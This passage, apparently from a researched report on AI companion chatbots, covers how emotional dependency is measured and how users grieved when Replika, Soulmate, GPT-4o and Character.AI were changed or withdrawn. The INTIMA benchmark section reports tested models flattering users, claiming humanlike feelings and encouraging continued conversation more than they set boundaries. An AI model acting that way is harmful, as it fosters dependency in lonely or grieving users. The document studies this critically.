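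The suggestion is sensible, but the true correlation is probably weaker than .69. Participants reported their purposes and their problems in the same survey, and the problematic use scale covers turning to AI for relief from helplessness or anxiety, so part of the correlation may come from asking about the same thing twice. The survey also measured purpose only once, so it could not show whether anyone's use had shifted. Emotional use is common and often harmless, and monitoring it means analysing some of the most private things people write. A company that monitors it should tell users and keep the results away from its advertising and sales staff.

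### Testing the model's replies

Companies can also test the model before anyone becomes attached to it. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA*, a benchmark of 368 messages that a user seeking companionship might send. They identified 32 behaviours in 53 Reddit posts about emotionally significant experiences with AI, then had three language models write messages that displayed those behaviours.

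In one message, a grateful user called the AI "the only one who truly understands me". Google's Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day", adding that it meant this in a manner of speaking. Claude Sonnet 4 was also warm but encouraged the user to nurture relationships with people.

Another model, Qwen-3, rated each reply as low, medium or high on a list of traits. Some traits reinforce companionship, such as flattery, humanlike claims, attempts to keep the user talking and suggestions that AI is better than people. Others maintain boundaries, such as directing the user to other people or refusing to act human. All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Gemma-3 did this the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least.

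A single ranking would hide how each model's behavior varied with the kind of message. When users described a romance or close friendship, Claude was the most likely of the four models to resist being treated as human. When they described loneliness, grief or mental health problems, Claude and Gemma-3 were the least likely to set boundaries, while OpenAI's o3-mini did better. A company could change which model looks safe by choosing which kind of message to test.

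INTIMA is quick to run and exposes no real user to harm, but each test consists of one message and one reply, whereas dependency develops over months. The benchmark counts some follow-up questions as attempts to keep the user talking, though a good listener asks them too. Longer replies scored higher on every kind of trait, so a model could change its scores just by writing less. Newer models have since replaced all four that Kaffee and colleagues tested.

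Using a single AI judge is another weakness. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), which applies INTIMA's labels to replies to users' disclosures, uses three judges and takes the most common rating. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.57 percent of cases, but this figure does not count cases in which two judges outvoted the third. Judges can also agree on a wrong rating, particularly if they learned similar habits in training.

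In OpenAI's own test of emotional reliance, reported in October 2025, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97 percent of difficult conversations, up from 50 percent for the previous version. Automated graders produced these scores. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for later models. It publishes the results of those tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release.

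The improvement is large, but the company wrote both the rules and the test. When OpenAI asked mental health clinicians to rate replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a grader that closely follows OpenAI's rules may still disagree with many experts about what a good reply is.

None of these scores measures a reply's effect on the reader. Kirk and colleagues' warmth scores come closer, because their trial measured how people responded to different levels of warmth over a month. A developer can use the same scale to roughly estimate how warm a new model is. INTIMA would be more informative if a similar trial tested which of its traits predict that users will have trouble stopping.

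### A measurement plan for a new memory feature

The preregistered trial by Akbulut and colleagues is a useful model for testing a companion that brings up the past unprompted, for example by asking the widower how Sunday's rehearsal went. But the trial lasted only five days, and its chatbot had instructions not to open conversations by mentioning the past.

The company should first test the companion's replies in long simulated conversations, with the feature on and off, and have people read a sample. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial.

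The company should then ask adult users to volunteer and randomly give half of them the new feature. The comparison group would keep the current version, and the companion would be equally warm in both groups. A third group, whose companion used the same memories but never mentioned them first, would show whether any effect came from the memory itself or from the companion bringing it up.

The main outcome should be the share of people who tried and failed to cut down in the past month and who also lost sleep, gave up time with others or saw no lasting benefit. Detecting a change in this share requires a larger trial than detecting a change in an average. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference in averages of 0.3 standard deviations. The company would need about 1,600 people per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 9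 percent, a number needed to harm of 33. About a quarter of Chandra and colleagues' participants dropped out within five weeks, so the company should recruit around 2,200 per group.

A six-month trial would give the companion time to build a history with each user. Monthly surveys should measure liking and wanting separately, and the last measure of wanting should come before the company reminds anyone that the trial is ending.

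Before it sees any results, the company should name the subgroups it will examine, including people who use the companion mainly for emotional support, people who already feel attached to it, the recently bereaved and people with mental health conditions. It would need to recruit extra people from these groups, since a handful of bereaved users, for example, would provide little evidence either way. Results from adults would not justify giving the feature to teenagers.

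An independent panel should check the results every month and be able to turn the feature off. It might do this if the affected share were three percentage points higher than in the comparison group. With 1,600 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The panel could also act on a smaller gap if several people came to serious harm, because wrongly delaying a memory feature does much less harm than wrongly continuing it. A trained person should immediately contact anyone who reports suicidal thoughts, and any participant should be able to switch the feature off without losing pay or stored memories.

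Finally, the company should find out what happens when people lose the feature. With consent given at the start, it could turn the feature off for a random half of those who had it, save their records so they can be restored, and survey both halves after two days, two weeks and three months. It should ask whether they miss the old companion, whether they have moved to a rival app and whether their sleep and friendships have changed. Sadness that fades within a week or two would suggest that they simply missed it. Repeatedly trying and failing to stay away from the app, while also losing sleep or neglecting friends, would suggest harmful dependency.

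## Grief when a chatbot is changed or withdrawn

Between 2023 and 2026, three companies changed or withdrew chatbots that many people were attached to. Replika's companions stayed available but stopped replying affectionately to users, Soulmate's companions disappeared, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, brought it back and then retired it. Users wrote enough about their losses for researchers to study their reactions.

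### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately and gave it 20 days to meet the authority's requirements. Replika faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Luka, the company behind Replika, tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Subscribers lost a feature they had paid for, and many also lost a partner that used to respond affectionately. Some free users, who had never had the feature, said their companion's personality had changed too.

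Users reportedly did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some described it as sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companion. The Replika subscriber who talked to her companion every night for a year would have qualified, but she could not have known that until then.

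Soulmate, another app for creating companions, closed in September 2023. Users realised a few days beforehand that it was in trouble, so they had a chance to say goodbye. Some users held digital funerals. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* quotes a man it calls Mike, whose companion was named Anne. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he said, adding that he hoped she could come back.

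On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. OpenAI had publicised the launch, but Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that users had no transition period. When they reopened an old GPT-4o conversation, everything they had written was still there, but GPT-5 now replied.

The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he said people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

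The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. That figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1 percent would still be 100,000 people.

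Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but most ChatGPT users had to choose another model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that one alternative, GPT-5.1, was itself removed from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

### How Reddit changed after the updates

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and his co-authors compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika update and the launch of GPT-5. They classified 54,861 posts by tone, main emotion, and whether the writer expressed loss or mentioned mental health. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in the Replika communities and from 20 to 33 percent in the ChatGPT ones. Sadness and anger about a loss also became more common in both.

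Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 percent of those about Replika and 15 percent of those about ChatGPT also used mental health terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". These percentages apply only to posts about loss, not to all posts or all users. Someone who writes "depressed" may mean a brief low mood or an illness, and De Freitas noted that the study captured language and made no clinical assessments.

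The larger rise among Replika users fits the app's focus on intimate relationships, but the companies' responses also differed. ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4o back within days, so they could use it for most of the 30 days after the launch. Luka did not reverse its update during the same period. ChatGPT's communities also include many people who use it only for work and had no companion to lose.

In an earlier paper on Replika, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 and used software to label their tone and emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on nearly every day until the data ended at the end of February. The data therefore can't show how long the distress lasted or whether it eased when Luka restored the old companions.

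To check whether the update was responsible, the researchers looked at the same weeks in 2022 and at a different Replika update in June 2023. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the update removed erotic roleplay, but fell by 1 point in the 2022 comparison and by 4 points around the other update. A seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. However, 11 points is less than half the rise reported in the 2026 paper, so the estimated size of the reaction seems to depend heavily on how researchers select and classify posts.

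The number of posts per day also roughly quadrupled. Upset people may have joined the discussion while contented users stayed quiet, in which case the typical user's mood changed less than the mood of the posts did. People also reacted with more than grief. Sadness was the most common emotion after the update, appearing in about 43 posts a day, but surprise, fear and anger each appeared in 30 or more a day. The differences between these emotions and sadness could have been due to chance.

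Smith and colleagues describe a survey from the same research project in which Replika users who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health soon after the update. This supports the idea that users were mourning a particular companion and not just a missing feature. But the survey could not establish whether the perceived change or the distress came first, and people who already feel low may be quicker to think their companion has become someone else.

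### What the #Keep4o protesters had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the protest against the removal of GPT-4o. Two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13 percent described practical dependence on it, with 6 percent counted in both groups. Another 59 percent fitted none of the study's ten categories.

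Some of the losses were practical. One person called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and how to instruct it. This is closer to ordinary reliance than to attachment, by the definitions used for the accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT, although these users could not switch as easily as she could.

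Some people wrote about losing a companion. One said of Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wrote to Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", which aptly describes a new model continuing an old conversation.

Lai also asked what turned private disappointment into an organised protest, and concluded that OpenAI's removal of choice was a key catalyst. Lai used software to search the posts for phrases about losing a choice and for language about rights, consent or fair treatment. This rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9 percent of the others. Grief and attachment were only slightly more common in posts about lost choice (19.3 against 13.4 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

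The evidence for a catalyst is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Language about lost choice and language about rights were correlated in the posts, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. The two also overlap in meaning, since a person who complains that OpenAI forced a model on them is close to saying that it should have asked for consent. The most striking figure, that 52 percent of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also used the language of rights, comes from only 31 posts. Posts that described a loss of choice in milder terms were no more likely to mention rights than posts that did not mention choice.

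The study does establish that the protesters had more than one grievance. Someone who wants a working tool, someone who misses Rui and someone who objects to having no say may all use the same hashtag. Restoring the model helps all three for a while, but a better replacement would satisfy only the person who wants a working tool.

### Why some users keep trying to get the companion back

Poonsiriwong and colleagues examined why people react so differently to similar events. They gathered posts from five Reddit communities and used a language model to find 86,551 that might concern the end or disruption of a bond with a chatbot. They then analysed about 800 by hand, in rounds, until two in a row produced no new ideas. This method is good for finding the ways people make sense of a loss, but it doesn't show how common each one is, and the researchers give no counts.

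Users' reactions depended largely on whom they held responsible for the change. Many, like the ChatGPT users in Lee and colleagues' study, believed their companion was intact but trapped by the company. One described theirs as stuck "behind the Safety Layer". These users asked for advice, reloaded old conversations and looked for ways around restrictions. Others thought the companion itself had changed, leaving nothing to restore, and were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over.

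Trying to restore a lost companion could prolong a user's distress. One user kept archives of letters and conversations and repeatedly loaded them into the chatbot, despite knowing that the companion would soon "glitch, and die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

Trying to repair the relationship seems harmful when it repeatedly fails and the user can't stop, but neither hope nor repair seems harmful in itself. Luka and OpenAI both reversed their decisions, at least for some users, so people who believed their companion might return were partly right. Lee and colleagues also interviewed ChatGPT users who kept a relationship going through similar work, such as maintaining memory documents.

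The way people use Reddit may also exaggerate the pattern. People who think a companion can be fixed post to ask for help, while those who have accepted its loss post to reflect on it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that a post's purpose affected how clearly they could tell whether its writer thought the loss was final. A person might well seek help and reflect on the loss in the same week, but appear in the data only once.

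Users who used words such as "death" had not always given up on the companion. Some meant a permanent end, but another reported having partly "reincarnated" a companion on Gemini. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) found a similar mixture when it asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, but most also coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate it on another platform, often with the companion's help.

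Lai found few such moves among the #Keep4o posts, and suggests that these users considered their companion inseparable from GPT-4o. That was certainly true of the person who wrote about Rui. But people who have moved a companion elsewhere have less reason to join a campaign to bring back a model. Soulmate's users also had no surviving service to campaign for.

Users who ended the relationship themselves generally seemed more at peace with its end. One had become overwhelmed by their dependency and set strict rules with the help of a different, non-romantic chatbot. The rules included no "one last message" and no replacement character, and the user kept to them "even when every part of me wanted to break them". Another user had realized through a companion chatbot that they were transgender, and left to live more fully offline, although leaving hurt.

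These people knew who had made the decision and why, which spared them much of the uncertainty that others faced. They may also have been readier to leave from the start, so the same ending might not have given closure to someone who wanted to stay. People who choose to leave can still grieve, as the married father who deleted his prince and knight did.

### Three ideas from research on grief

Psychologists developed their theories of grief for people who had lost other people. The popular five-stage account, which runs from denial to acceptance, is a poor guide to losing a chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues object that it assumes steady progress towards an ending, whereas an AI companion may change, return and change again. They draw instead on two ideas about kinds of loss and one about how people recover.

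Pauline Boss, an American family therapist, used the term ambiguous loss for a loss that a person can neither confirm nor rule out. Someone may be physically gone but still present in the family's thoughts, like a soldier missing in action, or may be physically present but no longer seem like themselves, like a parent with dementia. The Replika subscriber's loss resembles the second kind. Her companion still answered every night and remembered her sister, but it no longer treated her as a partner. She could not carry on as before, yet mourning would have felt premature.

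Disenfranchised grief, a term from the grief researcher Kenneth Doka, is grief that other people do not accept as legitimate. A bereaved husband can expect letters, time off work and a funeral, but colleagues may joke when a man tells them his chatbot has closed down. In August 2025, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a retired family of Anthropic models. Platformer wrote that it had been easy, "and not entirely unwarranted", to dismiss many of them as kooks.

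Banks warns that people may grieve deeply without support if others do not recognise the loss, according to Syracuse University. Many Soulmate users turned to online forums, where others understood. Ridicule or silence may plausibly make the grief worse, but the evidence is mainly users' own accounts. A stronger test would compare people whose friends took the loss seriously with people whose friends did not.

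In Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's dual process model, people adapt to a loss by moving back and forth between facing it, for example by looking at photographs or crying, and attending to the rest of life, for example by taking on new tasks or seeing friends. Both are necessary, and a person who gets stuck in either has more trouble recovering. Poonsiriwong and colleagues interpret endless repair as a way of getting stuck in facing the loss.

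The model is harder to apply to someone who recreates a companion on another service. If a Soulmate user builds a new Anne and talks to her much as before, he might be refusing to face the loss or getting on with his life. His behavior afterward is better evidence than the move itself. For example, spending every evening correcting the copy because it isn't quite Anne would suggest that he is stuck.

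| Event | What users could still reach | What remained uncertain | Ideas that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | The same companion, without its former affection | Why it had changed, and whether the change would last | Ambiguous loss |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | Only what they had saved | Whether a copy would be the same companion | Disenfranchised grief, and the dual process model for recovery |
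| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Old conversations, continued by GPT-5 | Whether GPT-4o would return, and then for how long | Ambiguous loss |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Old conversations with newer models, and GPT-4o through the programming interface | Much less, since users knew the date | Disenfranchised grief, and the dual process model for recovery |

These kinds of loss overlap, though which is most prominent varies by case. Other people could dismiss the grief in all four cases, and Mike's hope that Anne would return shows that even a complete shutdown can leave some ambiguity. The studies of GPT-4o by De Freitas and Lai cover only August 2025, so they can't show whether 15 days' notice made the final loss easier to accept.

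### Compared with losing a character, a partner or a person

The closure of Soulmate resembled the end of a long-running television series in that a company made the decision, a whole community lost its favourites at once, and people gathered online to mourn. However, fans of *Neighbours* can still enjoy old episodes just as before, while a saved conversation with Anne can be reread but not continued. Her replies were also written for Mike alone, so no other user lost quite the same companion.

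Replika's update was more like a breakup, because the companion was still there and seemed to be turning the user away, which a soap character never does. De Freitas and colleagues compare it to a sudden divorce. The comparison captures the feeling of rejection, but in a divorce someone can also lose a home, savings or time with their children.

De Freitas and colleagues came closest to measuring this grief directly. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they cared about no longer existed. Users rated how much they would mourn each one and how much meaning life would lose without it, and these ratings were combined into a score out of 100. They separately rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be.

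| Imagined loss | Mourning | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 75 | 81 |
| Replika companion | 64 | 75 |
| Favourite brand | 47 | 64 |

Replika users in the study expected to be as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their companion, but to mourn the companion more. This suggests that "mourning" was not just a stronger word for annoyance. Still, these were forecasts from people recruited through Replika's official online communities, about half of whom considered their companion a partner. The losses they compared also did not include the death of a friend or relative, so the study can't show that losing a chatbot hurts as much as bereavement.

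*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and concluded that users describe their distress in terms that resemble a breakup or disenfranchised grief. The studies' reports of anxiety, depression and withdrawal came largely from what people wrote online or told interviewers, not from clinical diagnoses.

People's descriptions still deserve to be taken seriously. The Soulmate users Banks heard from knew their companion was not a person and said their feelings were real regardless. But a person who writes "I am in full grief mode today" may feel better by the weekend or still be struggling a year later, and a reader can't tell which from a single post.

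The people in these studies are also not typical users. Lai's 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts, and Banks recruited through a forum for Soulmate users, though a few participants said they were only disappointed. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than average, but thinks ordinary users would be affected too. People who didn't much care had little reason to post, and those in the worst distress may have been unable to. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues included only studies that were free to read, so their review may have missed relevant work.

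Most of this research studies people only once or for a few weeks around the event. More closures are giving researchers a chance to follow users for longer. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen ended their companion features in July 2026, according to Sixth Tone, and Character.AI has barred minors from open-ended chat. When users know a closing date, researchers could survey them beforehand and again after a month, six months and a year, using established questionnaires about grief and depression. Banks obtained ethical approval for the Soulmate study in about a day, so short notice can be enough to start a study.

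### Whether grief is a sign of harmful dependency

Grief by itself shows that someone has lost something they valued. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on mental health software, describes distress after a sudden withdrawal as both a possibly expected response and a consumer protection issue. It separately discusses addiction-like use, whose signs include preoccupation, loss of control and continued use despite harm. A company that treats every grieving user as an addict would overlook its own part in causing the distress.

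The two people who ended their own relationships show that grief alone isn't enough to tell whether someone was dependent. Both were in pain afterwards. The one who needed strict rules had felt overwhelmed by the relationship and had to fight the urge to return, which fits the definition of harmful dependency. The one who left after coming out as transgender had gained something lasting and could stop when they chose.

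The user who kept reloading old letters is a harder case. Being unable to stop a painful habit is a sign of harmful dependency, but this user was trying to undo a loss. The post does not show whether the user had struggled to control their use while the companion was stable. If they hadn't, the disruption may have turned an attachment into a compulsion.

Posts that mention depression are just as hard to interpret. One #Keep4o user wrote that GPT-4o "brings me comfort and calms me down" when they felt depressed. Losing it may have hurt because it had helped, because the user had nobody else to turn to, or both. Serious distress is a good reason to offer that person support immediately, whether or not their earlier use was harmful.

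Some psychologists doubt that the evidence shows even attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review found that people form meaningful connections, but that the studies don't demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. This is a fair judgement of forum posts, since distress alone can't establish attachment.

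How users tried to replace their companions is better evidence. Most of Banks's Soulmate users wanted to recreate a particular persona, and the #Keep4o user wanted Rui, not just any friendly chatbot. This fits Ainsworth's test of irreplaceability, but it is unclear how many of them also relied on the companion for security.

Grief also cannot show whether a person was better off with the chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group and spent more time with people. But 84 percent of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and they knew they could resume using it, so the result may not apply to someone who has lost a chatbot partner.

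Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found accounts of people who put more time into human relationships after losing an AI companion, and of others whose grief remained unresolved. If someone sleeps better and sees more of their friends once the sadness has passed, the companion had probably been interfering with both, but if they are still isolated a year later, the companion may have been one of the few things that helped.

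## How to change or close a companion service

A company that changes or closes a companion service can't prevent all grief, but it decides how much warning users get, what they can keep, and whether they know the ending is final. Three companies made these decisions very differently in 2026.

### Qwen, Doubao and Character.AI

New Chinese rules against AI services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, and two large chatbots dropped their companion features the same day. Alibaba's Qwen closed its feature at once. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanently deleting the originals on 15 October, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Regulators had issued the rules in April, so both companies had about three months to prepare users before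 they took effect.

Doubao gave users a grace period, but the announcement still shocked Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, who called it "a bolt from the blue". Her Doubao companion was based on Scaramouche, a video game character, and at one time she talked to it for more than five hours a day. She understood the business and regulatory reasons, but felt that the company had disregarded what users had invested.

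Users also suspected their characters would be different on Maoxiang, because the two apps' servers aren't connected. One of them, Chen, had modelled a companion on her ex-boyfriend, uploaded recordings of his voice and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another version on a third platform, but the companion never felt the same.

Chen's is only one case, but it suggests that even a perfect copy of her companion might not have been good for her. Sixth Tone reported that her chatting had become an addiction that made her cling to the past. Moving a companion can preserve a harmful dependency as well as a harmless attachment.

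Character.AI's users had more time, but they didn't know whether the service would close. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would keep running while the company looked for a buyer, and would close if it found none. Subscriptions and billing continued, and users could export their data or delete their accounts. The company didn't promise any minimum notice before a closure. It linked to a page of general support resources for anyone upset by the news.

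Its next notice was much harder to follow. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), posted on 5 November, consists mostly of a court document about bids, objections and an auction. Anyone opposed to the sale had 13 days to file a written objection with a Delaware court and send it to a list of lawyers. Users who only wanted to know whether a character would survive had to work out that the auction on 1 December might decide that.

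The day after the auction, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the platform with a bid worth over $32 million. Accounts, characters and chat histories would move to the new owner so that existing users could continue without interruption. The accounts and data of under-18s would not move, and the company did not say what would happen to them.

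As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale of Character.ai's app and business. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around 31 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports roughly 21 million American accounts. Attorneys general from 42 states have objected to how the sale would treat users' chat histories.

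If the sale goes through, users will keep their characters only as long as the new owner keeps the models, prompts and filters behind them. They also had little time to learn who that owner would be. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until late November, when a judge required it to name the investment firm Octave Advisors. Someone who has confided in a character for two years can't sensibly decide whether to stay or delete their account without knowing who will hold the transcripts.

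### Four design principles

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for endings that do less psychological harm, and illustrate each one with an app mock-up. The third column of the table lists problems that testers would need to look for.

| Principle | What the mock-up does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closure, not ambiguous loss | Suggests an ending once the user has, for example, contacted a friend despite social anxiety, then marks it with a group ritual and a review of the user's progress | The user feels punished for making progress |
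| Restoration, not rumination | Invites the user to "explore a new story" and lists social skills they have used with real people | The new story becomes another reason to stay on the app |
| Practice, not artificial intimacy | Labels roleplay clearly, keeps an exit button in view and asks afterwards what the user learned | People who want romance or adventure go to a less careful app |
| Relatedness, not dependency | Suggests contacting a friend and helps the user write the message | The user has no friend to write to |

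In one version of the first mock-up, the companion proposes the ending and tells the user that the skills they practised "leave with you, not with me". This makes the ending explicit, but it could hurt the user. Some of the Reddit users Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied were distressed because a companion seemed to have broken up with them. An invitation to part that the user can decline therefore seems safer than an announcement that it is time to part.

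The mock-ups also depend on accurate memory. To congratulate the widower on reconnecting with people, the app would need a record of whom he had seen and what happened. Praising him for keeping in touch with a friend who has since died would spoil the farewell.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues have not tested the designs on users. They acknowledge that some people turn to AI companions because they lack access to human company, and that Western ideas of closure may not suit every culture. The principles are a reasonable starting point for experiments, but nobody yet knows whether they reduce grief or help anyone make friends.

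### Notice, tapering and a farewell

Character.AI made the fullest attempt at a managed ending so far a year before its bankruptcy, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company announced the change on 29 October 2025 and set a deadline of 25 November, 27 days later. Until then, minors could chat for a limited time each day, which started at two hours and was due to fall as the deadline approached, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*.

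The company also consulted teenagers through the nonprofit ConnectSafely about how to break the news clearly and without condescension. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* describes how the company apologised and gave teenagers time to download their chats. Many still grieved. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes one who "cried over it for days". Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much these measures helped, if at all.

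Advance notice lets people save their records, say goodbye and arrange other support. It can also prolong dread. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew the end date and still felt distress as it approached. Researchers have not compared notice periods, and doing so within one service would be hard because users who heard early would tell the others online. A company could more easily test how often to remind people.

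A tapering period reduces use in steps, which gives people time to find other ways to spend their evenings. Reducing the time available is probably kinder than making the companion colder. But a shrinking allowance could make people value the remaining minutes more, and a determined user can switch to a rival app. Tapering would also cut back the widower's regular conversations, which do him no harm. It is untested for companion chatbots, so it makes more sense to offer it than to impose it on every adult.

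A farewell can make clear that the relationship is over. Character.AI's closing message to teenagers, "A new chapter begins", was a poor way to tell them they would never speak to a character again. A better message would give the date of the last conversation, say that the service won't return and tell users where to find their records. If the companion also says goodbye, it should thank the user and not try to keep the conversation going.

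A final conversation doesn't suit everyone, and its effect is unknown. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial chose whether to have one, so the trial can't show whether saying goodbye helped. A company should also avoid inviting former users back for a last chat, because the invitation could undo months of effort by someone who has resolved not to send "one last message".

### Export, transfer and deletion

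An export gives users a copy of their history, but the file may be hard to read or arrive too late. Pi's *How do I copy, export, or share a conversation safely?* explains that the Pi chatbot provides a user's whole history as a single JSON file, a format designed for software rather than for reading. ChatGPT's export can take up to a week to arrive, and the download link expires, according to OpenAI. The export can't recover chats that the user has already deleted. A service with exports this slow could leave users with nothing if it closes the day after announcing its closure.

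Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend open, readable formats so that people can look back on the relationship and make sense of it. For the widower, that might mean an ordinary document with dates and names, plus a separate file that another chatbot could use. Records can also keep someone in the cycle of repair, as happened to the user who kept reloading old letters. A transcript may not contain what a person misses most. Olga Lopez, a 13-year-old Character.AI user, told reporters she was losing "the memories I had with these bots", although the company had let teenagers download their chats. The effect of an export on grief is untested.

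Transfer moves the persona and memory to another service, where the conversation can continue. Few companies offer an official way to do this. Anthropic, for example, does not let users import exported Claude data into another personal account. Third parties sometimes provide their own tools. JanitorAI, a rival chatbot company, offers a browser extension called *Character.ai Exporter* that copies characters out of Character.AI. Such tools are convenient, but the companies that make them stand to gain customers at a time when those customers are vulnerable.

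A transferred companion can also disappoint, as Chen's did, although some ChatGPT users in Lee and colleagues' study were fairly content with theirs. A short trial conversation before the move would let people judge for themselves. Transfer also raises a privacy problem. If Chen's recordings of her ex-boyfriend's voice moved with her data, another app would receive them, probably without his knowledge. A company should let users leave out such material.

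Telling users plainly what the company will delete helps them decide what to save and whether to hope for the companion's return. The notice should cover chats, memories, personas, voice recordings and backups separately, with a date for each. DeleteMe, which sells data-removal services, warns in its guide that deleting a Character.AI account permanently removes the user's access to chats and characters. A user can lose access without the company erasing every copy, so the company should explain which will happen.

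Telling people bluntly that deletion is permanent may upset them, but vague wording could keep them waiting for years. Chen said she would gladly pay if Doubao ever reopened the feature. Research on ambiguous loss implies that certainty would help someone like her, but this is untested.

### Support for people at risk and a check before an update

Some users rely on a companion to get through the day. Futurism's *Big Changes* quotes a severely depressed Character.AI user who worried about losing access under the new age checks and said of the app, "It kinda keeps me alive". The user also called relying on AI unhealthy. A company can't safely assume that either removing the app or leaving it in place would help this person.

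Before the 2025 ban, Character.AI added emotional support tools and arranged for two organisations, Koko and ThroughLine, to help at-risk users find support outside the app. This is better than a link at the bottom of a bankruptcy notice, because someone in despair may not read that far. Support could still fail if it ends on the day the service closes, or if the person who answers finds the loss ridiculous. A company should brief the staff who answer and offer support to everyone, since software that tries to identify people at risk will miss some of them. There is no evidence yet on how much such support helps users through a closure.

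Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend a formal impact assessment before major updates. The company would ask whom users are likely to blame and whether they will be able to tell if the change is permanent. It could adapt De Freitas and colleagues' method by showing volunteers sample replies from the old and new versions, then asking how much the companion has lost its identity and how much they would mourn it. If the scores were high, the company could revise the update or keep the old version available longer.

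The questions gave sensible results for imaginary updates, but nobody has shown that they predict reactions to real ones. Volunteers may overestimate their distress, and the most attached users may refuse to try a new version at all. A company could also do the assessment and then ignore the results. To make that harder, the company should decide in advance what score would delay the release, and give someone outside the product team the power to enforce the delay.

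### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise when models retire

Retiring a model can affect people attached to a general assistant in the same way as closing a service. OpenAI promised "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again but did not specify how many days. ChatGPT users got 15 days, while developers kept access for longer.

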